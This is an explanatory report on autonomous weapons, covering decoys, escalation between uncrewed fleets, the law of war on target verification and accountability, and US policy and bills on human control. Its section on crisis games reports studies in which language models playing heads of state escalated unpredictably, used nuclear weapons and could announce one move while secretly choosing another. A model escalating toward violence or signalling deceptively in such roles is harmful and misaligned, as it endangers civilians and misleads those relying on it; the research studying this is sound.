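A target profile stays the same until somebody changes it, which gives an enemy time to study it. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators read the unencrypted code of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia and found its target types. The city then began trying to disguise such objects, according to Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat*.

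In that case, deception protected civilians. An army can also use it to hide its real weapons, or to draw attacks onto things that only resemble them. Suppose ten one-way drones are hunting missile launchers in an area with five real launchers and 15 dummies, and all 20 match the target profile. If the drones attack ten of them at random, they will destroy 2.5 real launchers on average. If a person looking at the pictures could rule out ten of the dummies, the drones could attack all ten remaining objects, including the five real launchers.

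People can sometimes do this because they use information that is not in the profile. A crew may wonder why a valuable launcher is standing unguarded in the open, or remember that the last one in that field was a fake. Software that only compares an image with stored examples does not use such information. In Glavred's *РЕБ безсилий* (2026), the military analyst Oleksii Hetman described a Lancet found in central Kyiv as matching its camera image to a template, without any wider reasoning.

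Armies fooled human crews with decoys long before drones existed. A human reviewer who sees only a small picture and the computer's label may do little better than the software, especially with ten seconds to decide. More sensors can make a machine harder to fool.

The more serious difference is that drones with the same profile make the same mistakes. A trick that fools one will fool a hundred, and if they are out of contact, nobody can update them until they return. Human crews vary, and one that discovers a trick can warn the rest. Deception also makes the drones' test results misleading. A drone may still give a dummy launcher a score of 0.97, as it did for real launchers in testing, even though only one in four objects with that score is now real. A commander who expects deception should therefore give shorter permissions and use fewer drones at a time until someone has examined what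 the first ones hit.

### Two forces that both follow their orders

In a hypothetical case, two navies patrol a strait with uncrewed boats under weapons hold, and both define self-defence to include defending other boats on the same side. One boat mistakes a flare for an attack and fires a single shot at a boat from the other navy. That boat and a neighbouring one each fire back, and from then on every shot draws two in reply. If each round takes ten seconds, the boats fire 64 shots one minute after the first, bringing the total to 127, when the two commanders may just be receiving their first reports.

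Every boat except the first, which made an error, has followed its orders, and each commander can truthfully say that the other side's boats were attacking. People could get into the same kind of fight, but each round would usually take longer, and some people would hesitate or ask what was happening. A limit on return fire would help. If each commander had allowed the fleet only four shots before needing further permission, the exchange would have ended after at most eight.

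Analysts call the large-scale version of this a "flash war". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists it among the common worries about military AI, along with unintended escalation caused by the speed of autonomous weapons.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes an early test of the idea, a wargame in which human players commanded partly automated forces. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. This is risky because a permission loosened as a signal also applies to any machine that meets the enemy while it is in force. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. This was a single exploratory game, so it shows that such escalation is possible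 but not how likely it is.

### AI systems in crisis games

Researchers have since put five language models in the role of head of state. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the experiment, all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The most erratic model was the only one its developers had not trained on human feedback.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

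Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and the other side could not tell them from deliberate attacks. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included threats and alerts. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

One model, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, and something else in those scenarios may have contributed. The result is not an argument against expiry times on firing permissions, because the side that was behind at the deadline lost the game and so had a reason to gamble, whereas a drone loses nothing when its permission runs out. Its commander might still feel some pressure to fire in the last few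 minutes.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested single decisions instead of whole games. They gave eight models 151 scenarios as multiple-choice questions, varied the country and the wording, and asked each version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but every model chose to use them in less than 2 per cent.

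These results look much more restrained than Payne's, possibly because a model answering a single question never has to respond to a rival's last move. That would fit the example of the boats, where the trouble came from the exchange and not from either side's orders. But the two studies also used different models and different options, so comparing them cannot show whether this explanation is right.

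The answers in the larger study were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent when the model was advising North Korea but 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether the associations of a particular language can strengthen restraint. Jensen and colleagues report its finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A headquarters that tests an AI adviser once, with one wording, will learn little about what it would recommend in a real crisis.

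None of these models controlled a weapon. The studies are better evidence about AI systems that might advise a commander on loosening firing permissions than about drone software, which matches objects to a profile and has no strategy.

### Machines that can afford to wait

Automation could also make a crisis safer, because people often shoot out of fear. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 fired because it believed it was under attack. An uncrewed battery in the same place could have waited to see whether the aircraft changed course, since it would have risked only equipment.

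The threshold model gives the same result. The crewed ship under missile attack had a threshold of 0.17, with the harm from holding fire (M) set at 50 and the harm from a wrong shot (W) at 10. With nobody aboard, M might be only 2, which would raise the threshold to 10/12, or 0.83. The commander could set the uncrewed ship to hold fire until a contact was fairly certain to be hostile, or even until something had hit the ship. This works only if the machine is not protecting people. If an uncrewed battery were guarding an air base full of people, the commander would have nearly as much reason to let it fire early as if it had a crew.

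An enemy can also exploit restraint that it has learned to expect. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then acted accordingly. Its opponents concluded that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four of those games against other models. RAND's wargame likewise suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

Restraint may still be worthwhile when the other side does not return it. Breaking Defense reports on a tabletop game by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution about how uncrewed ships and aircraft could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules, even if China refused or broke them, as the best way to avoid accidents and escalation by algorithm. A side gives up little by following collision-avoidance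 rules alone. Ordering boats to take the first hit would mean losing some, which a commander can accept more easily when they have no crew.

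## Whether a decision made in advance satisfies the law of war

Commanders may choose restraint, for example by ordering uncrewed boats to take the first hit, but they cannot loosen the limits set by the law of war. The main limits on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but the treaty's central rules on attacks bind every state as customary law. With an autonomous weapon, the commander decides to attack before anyone knows what the target will be. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander who decides that early can comply with the rules.

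### What the rules require

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, and a hotel qualifies by its use, but only while it houses troops. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers gain protection if they surrender or if wounds or sickness leave them defenceless. Forces also may not deny quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

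In case of doubt, the Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not a military objective. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, University of Exeter, 2026) compares how much doubt national manuals tolerate. Britain presumes civilian status only when there is "substantial doubt". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation.

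Sari prefers a variable standard, in which the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. This is close to the threshold model, under which a ship under missile attack could fire at an object that had only a one in five chance of being a missile. Under Norway's standard, the ship could fire only if the object was more likely than not to be a lawful target of some kind, such as a missile or an enemy decoy.

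The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57 of the Protocol adds precautions. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are lawful, and must choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military needs into account.

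### Verifying a target that nobody has found yet

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, thinks a commander can satisfy it in advance, but only under tight limits. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activating the weapon, they must do this beforehand for every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time during its mission, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. This is practical only if very few kinds of object could trigger a strike, so the ICRC wants short missions, small areas without civilians, and targets that are military by nature.

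Sari thinks that activation is too early to complete the duty to verify a target. His argument has five steps:

1. The duty applies to "the objectives to be attacked", which are particular people and objects. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry.
2. Verification has four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such a target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is that target. Sari calls the last part individuation.
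3. The duty continues until the attack. Danish and Norwegian military manuals state that putting a target on an approved list does not discharge it.
4. When a commander activates a weapon that finds its own targets, there is no particular object to confirm yet, so the commander cannot complete the fourth part.
5. Either nobody can ever use such a weapon lawfully, or the machine may carry out the rest of the duty.

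Sari accepts the second conclusion. He points out that neither the ICRC nor most states consider all autonomous weapons unlawful. Article 57 places the duty on people, but he finds nothing in it that requires them to do every step themselves.

Court rulings support his first step. In judging the 1991 shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked for credible intelligence that identified the specific target as military, and found none. It was not enough to assert that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls.

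### How two weapons divide the work

Sari tests his argument on two configurations based on Israeli weapons. One is the Harpy, which flies to an area, detects radar signals and dives onto the source of any that match its library of enemy air-defence radars. The other is loosely modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera. Aircrews normally assign a target to each SPICE-250, but Sari imagines a version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and artillery.

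| Task | Harpy | Freer version of the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which class of target is lawful | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Define a match and how certain it must be | People, with a library of radar signals | People, with software that learns what each type looks like |
| Search the area | Weapon | Weapon |
| Compare what it finds with the profile | Weapon, by radar signal | Weapon, by learned visual features |
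| Choose among several matches | Not part of Sari's example | Weapon, by criteria that people set |
| Confirm the target before impact | Weapon, which breaks off if the radar goes silent | Weapon, which tracks the target until it strikes |

In both cases, people make the legal decision about the class of target and the weapon applies it to a particular object. The Harpy's task is simpler because the signal it detects also defines the class. The camera-guided weapon uses visual features as a proxy for the legal category, so an old howitzer outside a museum might match the profile as well as one in use. Sari adds that if the software can change its own target profile or standard of certainty, it begins to remake the legal decision instead of applying it.

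The ICRC could answer Sari's fifth step by saying that the weapon makes only a technical match, because the commander has already judged that anything matching the profile in that area is lawful to attack. Sari doubts that anyone can separate the technical work from the legal work so neatly. The ICRC's answer is convincing for the Harpy, since a commander can know fairly well what else transmits like an enemy radar, but weaker for the camera-guided weapon, because the commander may not know what else the software will match to the profile.

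Verifying the target is not enough to satisfy proportionality for either weapon. A Harpy can correctly identify an enemy radar without detecting the hospital next to it. Sari argues that the proportionality rule, too, applies only once there is a particular target, and he sees three ways to comply. The weapon could send its sensor data to people who make the judgment, which takes time. It could make the judgment itself, but nearly everyone agrees that current AI cannot do this. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. The last option is the easiest to build, but the weapon would pass up many lawful targets, and a Harpy would need more than a radar receiver to detect the risk.

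### Whether the analysis has to be human

In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020), a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues that Article 57 does not require a human to perform the analysis it calls for. He thinks that weapons may come to do this analysis as well as people or better, and would therefore hold them to the "best application possible" of the law rather than the best "humanly possible". If software made fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier, requiring the soldier to decide would lead to more civilian deaths.

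He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually. In Ney's view, the purpose of the treaties is to protect civilians, and human control is one way to do that.

Jensen also borrows a scenario from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot attacks an enemy position in bad weather without seeing it. A team that includes a lawyer has approved the target, and the pilot relies on the team's briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. The pilot doesn't gather intelligence about the target or analyze it legally. The scenario shows that many people and machines already share the work of a lawful attack. It is less helpful on the point in dispute, because the team had examined that particular target before the pilot took off.

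Article 36, a British campaign group named after the article of the Protocol that requires states to review the legality of new weapons, takes the opposite view. In a 2016 paper, its managing partner, Richard Moyes, argues that machines carry out a process rather than apply legal rules, and that a person has to anticipate the results and judge whether the attack is lawful. In his view, a state that claims to have programmed this judgment into a weapon has given up a responsibility that the law assigns to people.

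Jensen also quotes a practical objection from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian. Legal terms such as "proportionate" are deliberately imprecise so that people can consider context, but a system that learns from examples needs precise labels. Two careful officers may disagree about whether the same attack was excessive, in which case the programmer has no correct answer to train the system on.

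Jensen attributes these limits to technology rather than law. He accepts that a state may not field a weapon that cannot comply with the precautions, and he expects legal reviews to test whether a weapon can. His reading could therefore permit future machines, but it does not make any existing weapon lawful. It is also hard to see how a reviewer would test a machine's proportionality judgments without a group of people whose answers count as correct.

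Sari rejects a general requirement for human judgment, but he thinks the law will often require it in practice. If people can verify targets more reliably than the machine and it is feasible to involve them, they must take part under the duty to do everything feasible. If waiting for them would destroy nearly all the military advantage, he would let a sufficiently capable machine carry out all four parts of verification.

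The ICRC adds that a weapon's speed does not excuse a commander's failure to take precautions. If another weapon would have let a person step in and prevent harm, the commander may have had to use it. In the reported 2024 test near Bakhmut, for example, the law may have required the unit to attack with piloted drones, unless the unit had good reason to think at the time that jamming made this impractical.

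### What counts as one attack

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but does not say how long one attack can last. This matters because verification, proportionality and the other precautions apply to each attack.

Suppose a commander sends drones over a district for a week with permission to strike military vehicles. If the whole week counts as one attack, a single decision beforehand might cover every strike. Counting the week as one attack could also change the proportionality calculation. Suppose the commander expects 30 strikes to destroy 30 vehicles and kill 15 civilians, 12 of them in one strike on a lorry beside a market. The commander might defend one civilian death for every two vehicles over the week, but 12 deaths for one lorry would be much harder to justify if that strike were judged separately.

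| What counts as an attack | When somebody must assess it | Effect on the week-long mission |
|---|---|---|
| The whole mission | Once, before launch | One decision covers every strike |
| Each strike, starting at activation | Before launch, for every possible strike | The commander must foresee a week of changing circumstances |
| Each strike, starting when the weapon selects a target | After the weapon selects it | A person must assess each target, or a machine must be able to |

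The ICRC holds the view in the second row. A week-long firing permission covering an inhabited district would probably fail its test, because nobody could foresee what would be near each vehicle. Under the view in the third row, autonomous weapons would be unlawful if only a person may make the assessment, but under Sari's argument, a capable machine could lawfully make it.

Moyes, whose paper draws on joint work with Heather Roff, argues that people must exercise judgment and control over each attack. One attack can include several strikes on several objects, but it needs limits in time, space or purpose. A machine must not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgment. He worries that autonomy will gradually stretch the meaning of "attack" from a local action to an entire operation. If that happened, a state could approve a new weapon after legal review even though the weapon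 itself had weakened the legal test.

Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that military advantage should be judged from the attack as a whole, which is a respectable argument for grouping strikes together. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes serve a common aim, for example when loitering weapons hit several radars in one operation against an air-defence system. Even then, the attack must have defined limits, and the advantage of each expected strike must be weighed in light of that operation. The drone strikes in the district serve no comparable aim, since the drones attack whatever military vehicles appear that week.

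### Meaningful human control

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for the standard it wants. Moyes lists four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and understandable to its users
- accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the place where it will operate
- timely human judgment, with the possibility of stepping in
- people who can be held accountable

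He adds that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer mission gives the user less control, because the user can predict less about what the weapon will encounter. A large area of sea may still be easier to understand than a small area on land.

States disagree about whether the law already contains this standard. Jensen reports that Greece and Germany think the law requires some human control over the selection and attack of targets, while the United States regards such control as useful but not legally required. Moyes himself presents the phrase as a starting point for discussion. He thinks existing law implies some human judgment over each attack but does not settle how much is enough.

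Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, make the standard more specific with their if-then rules. By default, a person would have to choose each target, though software could suggest candidates. The exceptions could include:

- **Targets chosen during planning:** a person has to approve the attack, after checking that nothing relevant has changed.
- **People, or vehicles and buildings with people inside, in places without civilians:** a person has to approve each attack, so that somebody can look for soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
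- **Purely defensive systems against incoming shells and rockets:** the machine may fire while a person supervises and can stop it.

Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, swarming or learned decision-making, would strongly favour the stricter default. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a Dutch proposal to treat control at the planning stage as sufficient. They think such control might be enough for known targets, but not for a weapon that searches for hours, because the conditions that justified its launch may have changed by the time it strikes.

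This model rightly sets different rules for a rocket interceptor and a drone searching a city. But it seems too strict about the Harpy. Because the Harpy loiters, the model would push it towards the default, under which a person chooses each radar, even though its target profile is one of the clearest available. A short search over an area without civilians may be more predictable than the model's general treatment of loitering implies.

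### Incoming missiles

Permission for a ship or battery to fire automatically at incoming missiles is the easiest to justify. A missile is a military objective by nature and will remain one during the seconds before it hits. People can define the target in advance by speed, course and altitude, and may not feasibly be able to check anything more once it appears. A missile raid also has a natural beginning and end, so the defence against it can reasonably be called one attack.

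The ICRC notes that armed forces already use supervised weapons this way. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept this use as long as somebody can stop the system. Sari's argument is also consistent with it, since the machine applies a legal decision people have made about a very distinctive class of object.

The remaining legal risk is that something civilian could meet the same criteria. If airliners cross the area, the crew needs criteria that no airliner is likely to meet, or a person has to check the doubtful cases. The commander also has to consider where debris will fall if the system intercepts missiles over a city, though letting the missiles through would often do more harm.

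### Warships in a declared zone

A navy might announce a zone in which its uncrewed boats will attack enemy warships. Warships are military objectives by nature and are usually easy to tell from merchant ships. This could meet the ICRC's tests if the zone is free of civilian traffic, the permission lasts only a short time and people can still intervene.

The target profile has to distinguish enemy warships from other warships, though. A neutral navy's frigate may have the same shape or be the same model. Hospital ships are protected, and so is a warship that has surrendered. A lawful target may also be close to a ferry, or may have just taken rescued civilians aboard. Before launch, the commander has to decide how the boats will recognise these cases, or require the boats to refer the decision to a person if they cannot.

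Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably require a person to approve every attack, because warships have crews. Jensen would allow the boats to attack by themselves if they could apply the precautions correctly. On his reading, the boats need a way to deal with the ferry, which a profile that recognises only hulls does not provide.

Announcing the zone does not make the civilians inside it lawful targets. A fishing crew that stays may have missed the warning, ignored it or lost engine power, and none of these counts as taking part in the fighting. The announcement is a precaution that can reduce the number of civilians at risk, but the attacker still has to verify targets and weigh the expected harm to any civilians who remain. The zone may also help identify hostile vessels, because a fast vessel that enters it and ignores repeated calls is more likely to be hostile. The commander can weigh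 this behavior as evidence, but the crew may still be civilian.

The same principle applies on land. Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, defended attacks by citing the military character of the zones where they took place. As Sari recounts, the tribunal's appeals judges rejected this defense in 2009. They held that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants case by case, and looked at the status of the people targeted in specific incidents. This reasoning also undermines the theory that anyone who stayed in a free-fire zone in Vietnam could be treated as an enemy.

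### Anything that moves

An order that permits attacks on anything that moves in an area fails these tests almost anywhere people may be present. Movement does not make a person a combatant or an object a military objective. The order also reverses the rule on doubt, because it permits attacks on moving objects that nobody can identify. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing what, besides enemy military vehicles, could trigger a strike.

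Even the more permissive legal readings do not support permission to fire at anything that moves in an area. Jensen would let a machine perform the analysis that Article 57 requires, but a motion detector does not perform it. Sari would let a machine apply a lawful description to particular objects, but "moving" is not a lawful description.

A commander's best defence would be that reconnaissance had already shown that only enemy fighters and military equipment were in the area. The order would then rest on a decision about everything inside the boundary, as the ICRC's approach requires. The commander could also cite minefields, because a mine attacks whoever sets it off, yet states that have not joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines may still use them under certain conditions.

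Those conditions weaken the comparison. According to the ICRC, the mine rules that states agreed in 1996 include fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines remain active. Most states later decided that these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines. Fencing also does not work for drones, because they roam.

Even if every civilian has left, the order still puts wounded or surrendering fighters at risk. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people endanger them and could violate the ban on denying quarter. In its position paper, the ICRC considers the danger greatest when these weapons are used in swarms or otherwise on a large scale, because repeated strikes on people who are out of action could leave no survivors.

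The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The call for a new ban reflects disagreement among states about what existing law forbids, and does not mean that existing law permits these weapons freely. An order limited to an area containing only uncrewed machines would avoid most of these objections, but somebody would have to make sure that no people entered the area while the permission lasted.

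### Who answers for an unlawful attack

A commander commits a war crime by knowingly ordering an attack on civilians, or by launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, whether soldiers or machines carry it out. Command responsibility is a separate form of liability for crimes that subordinates commit. It applies if the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

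An operator can be guilty of launching an attack that he knows is unlawful, and a superior's order does not excuse a plainly criminal attack. An operator who sees that a drone is about to hit an ambulance must stop it if he can. A developer has usually written the software long before anyone chooses the place or the target. To convict a developer, prosecutors would generally have to show that he knowingly helped with a crime. A defective weapon might also lead to a civil claim, though American law often shields military contractors. The state owes compensation for violations by its armed forces even if no court convicts an individual.

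Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this can leave an "accountability gap". A weapon might do something that would be a war crime if a person had chosen to do it. The operator could say that he only activated it, the commander that its behaviour was unpredictable, and the developer that someone else decided how to use it. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. If prosecutors can't prove that any of them had the necessary state of mind, nobody is criminally liable.

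Jensen replies that the law, read properly, leaves no gap. He takes "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to cover every level of command, including whoever sends the weapon into battle, and he extends responsibility to the people who develop, review and approve it. This answers the claim that no human has a duty, but it does not show that a court could convict any of them. People can share responsibility for a bad decision without any one of them having the intent that a crime requires.

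Command responsibility also applies imperfectly to machines, because it covers crimes by subordinates and a drone cannot form criminal intent. The commander's own decision to release the weapon is the firmer basis for liability. Command responsibility still matters when a junior officer issues an unlawful permission and a superior who knows about it leaves it in force.

The size of the gap depends partly on the permission. If a commander orders attacks on anything that moves in a district where he knows families live, prosecutors can point to the order and to what he knew. Guilt is harder to assign when a careful order goes wrong, as with the muddy ambulance that the drone was free to attack two minutes after the duty officer's refusal. The commander may have believed a refusal would last, while the programmer followed a specification that did not cover this. The officer knew the vehicle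 was an ambulance, so she would be the most legally exposed of the three if she saw the second attack coming and could have stopped it.

In ordinary warfare, many civilians also die through mistakes for which no court convicts anyone. Jensen cites Laura Dickinson's proposal to rely more on administrative accountability, which includes inquiries, disciplinary measures and changes to procedure. An inquiry could find that the staff should have tested what happened after a refusal, without proving that anyone intended to hit an ambulance. It would need the order, the test results and the drone's records, including the officer's refusal.

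## The rules governments have adopted and are negotiating

The law of war leaves commanders a wide choice of firing permissions, and governments have begun to add their own rules. Most of these rules use phrases such as "human judgment" or "human control", which are hard to apply to a particular order, even though they sound strict. It is more useful to compare the rules by which of the eight steps, from "never fire" to "anything that moves", a commander could still choose under each one.

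### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is one of the most detailed national rules. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

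A commander can exercise this judgment entirely before launch, so the directive does not require a human in the loop. It also does not ban any type of weapon, as Michael Horowitz told reporters when his office revised it (Breaking Defense).

The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator. The limit on area was new in 2023. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum for either. If a commander intends a 12-hour search of 400 square kilometres, a drone that keeps to those limits complies.

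The strongest control is a senior review. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The reviewers check the testing plans, the legal review and whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

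Whether a weapon needs this review depends on how its targets are chosen. The weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects a particular target or a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, but not if the operator selects only a type of tank.

| Permission the weapon is built for | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Never fire | Unarmed machines are outside the directive |
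| Weapons hold | No senior review if a person orders every shot; if the machine can defend itself without asking, it counts as autonomous |
| A person confirms each target | No senior review, if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| One named target | No senior review, if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Weapons tight | Senior review, with exceptions for defence |
| A listed class of target inside a marked area and time | Senior review, with exceptions for defence |
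| Weapons free | Senior review, with exceptions for defence |
| Anything that moves in the area | Senior review, with exceptions for defence; the law of war forbids the order almost anywhere people may be present |

The directive treats the last four steps alike, although they differ greatly in how many wrong targets they expose to attack. Its exceptions for defence do not distinguish between them either. A supervised gun that protects a crewed ship or base against a sudden or overwhelming attack needs no senior review if it fires only at equipment, whether it runs under weapons tight or weapons free.

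Another exception covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre points out that it does not require the attack to be sudden or overwhelming. His examples of targetable equipment include aircraft and vehicles, which may have people inside. An uncrewed boat could therefore have a mode for firing on crewed patrol boats that no senior official had reviewed, as long as an operator could stop it. The weapon would still need tests and an ordinary legal review, and rules of engagement would still apply. Even so, two fleets in such an encounter could each escalate while following their orders.

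The senior officials review a weapon before a commander sets its firing permission for a particular fight. The directive requires new approval if the software, mission, surroundings or targets change substantially. If the officials approved a drone only for hunting radars, a commander would need new approval to send it after lorries. Approval for military vehicles in general would give the commander much more freedom.

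The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines, so it probably would not apply to a new version of CAPTOR, the mine that released a torpedo at submarines. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the American military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly said so.

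### The rewrite that was due in September

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which may contain some of the new policy.

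The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what the update might change. It calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and does not mention human approval of individual targets. But it requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action.

If the Pentagon applied that definition strictly to weapons, the definition would be tougher than the 2023 directive in one respect. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has no link, so a launch like Ukraine's 2024 test near Bakhmut would not meet it. But the Pentagon could also interpret "corrective action" to include fixing the software before the next mission, and then the requirement would rule out very little.

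A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rushed update could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). An ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident.

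He asked six questions, including how the update would prevent friendly fire, whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who was working on civilian harm. His letter is mainly about testing and safeguards. He did not ask which permissions commanders may give, even though a decoy meant to provoke an attack on civilians would be much more likely to work under weapons free than under weapons tight.

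### Proposals for a legal minimum

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so several members of Congress want to put some requirements into law. The proposal that has advanced furthest is a section of the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review, but add requirements to allow supervision, provide a way to intervene or terminate, and record how a weapon selected its targets. It would also forbid autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, which would put the "never fire" step into law for one kind of weapon.

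Other proposals differ in ways that matter most when a drone is out of contact. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a July House bill by Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs. Barrett also drafted a narrower amendment to the defence bill, and the Office of Senator Slotkin (2026) published a separate Senate bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, proposes a minimum time for a human decision.

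| Proposal | Main requirement | Likely effect on a drone that has lost its link |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's draft | Human judgment, supervision and a way to intervene or terminate | It may have to stop, unless an automatic cutoff is enough |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs bill | Oversight, approval or a human in the loop; for five years, commanders must check AI-generated targets against a source that is not AI; missile defence is exempt | It could hardly attack anything it had found by itself |
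| Slotkin bill | Human judgment and supervision for lethal force; other uses must follow the directive of January 2023 | Depends on whether supervision has to continue until the attack |
| Barrett amendment | Human judgment for offensive lethal force, under the directive or its successor | It could do whatever the current directive allows |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | At least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack; commanders can waive this, and urgent defence is exempt | It would need a commander's waiver |

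Slotkin's bill names the 2023 version of the directive, so loosening the directive later would not change what the law requires. Barrett's amendment, by contrast, accepts "any successor regulation", which would let the Pentagon change the law's requirements by revising the directive.

Five seconds is also a very low minimum, since it would let one reviewer approve 12 attacks a minute. The West Point cadets had longer than that to identify an aircraft, and wrong AI advice still misled some of them. The effect of the rule would depend on what happened if the reviewer didn't respond within five seconds. If that counted as refusal, a person would in effect confirm each target. If the weapon could then fire anyway, the person would have only a short chance to veto the attack, an arrangement that Noel Sharkey considers unacceptable.

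Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that jamming provides the strongest military case for letting weapons act alone, but adds that a mistake is most dangerous under jamming because nobody can recall the weapon. The group's waiver would let commanders decide whether to allow weapons to act alone, though they would still have to make an explicit exception. The rule would make little difference in a war like Ukraine's if commanders waived it before every mission with jamming.

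One critic quoted by Small Wars Journal thinks putting the directive into law is necessary but not enough, because a vague duty of oversight could preserve only the appearance of control. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

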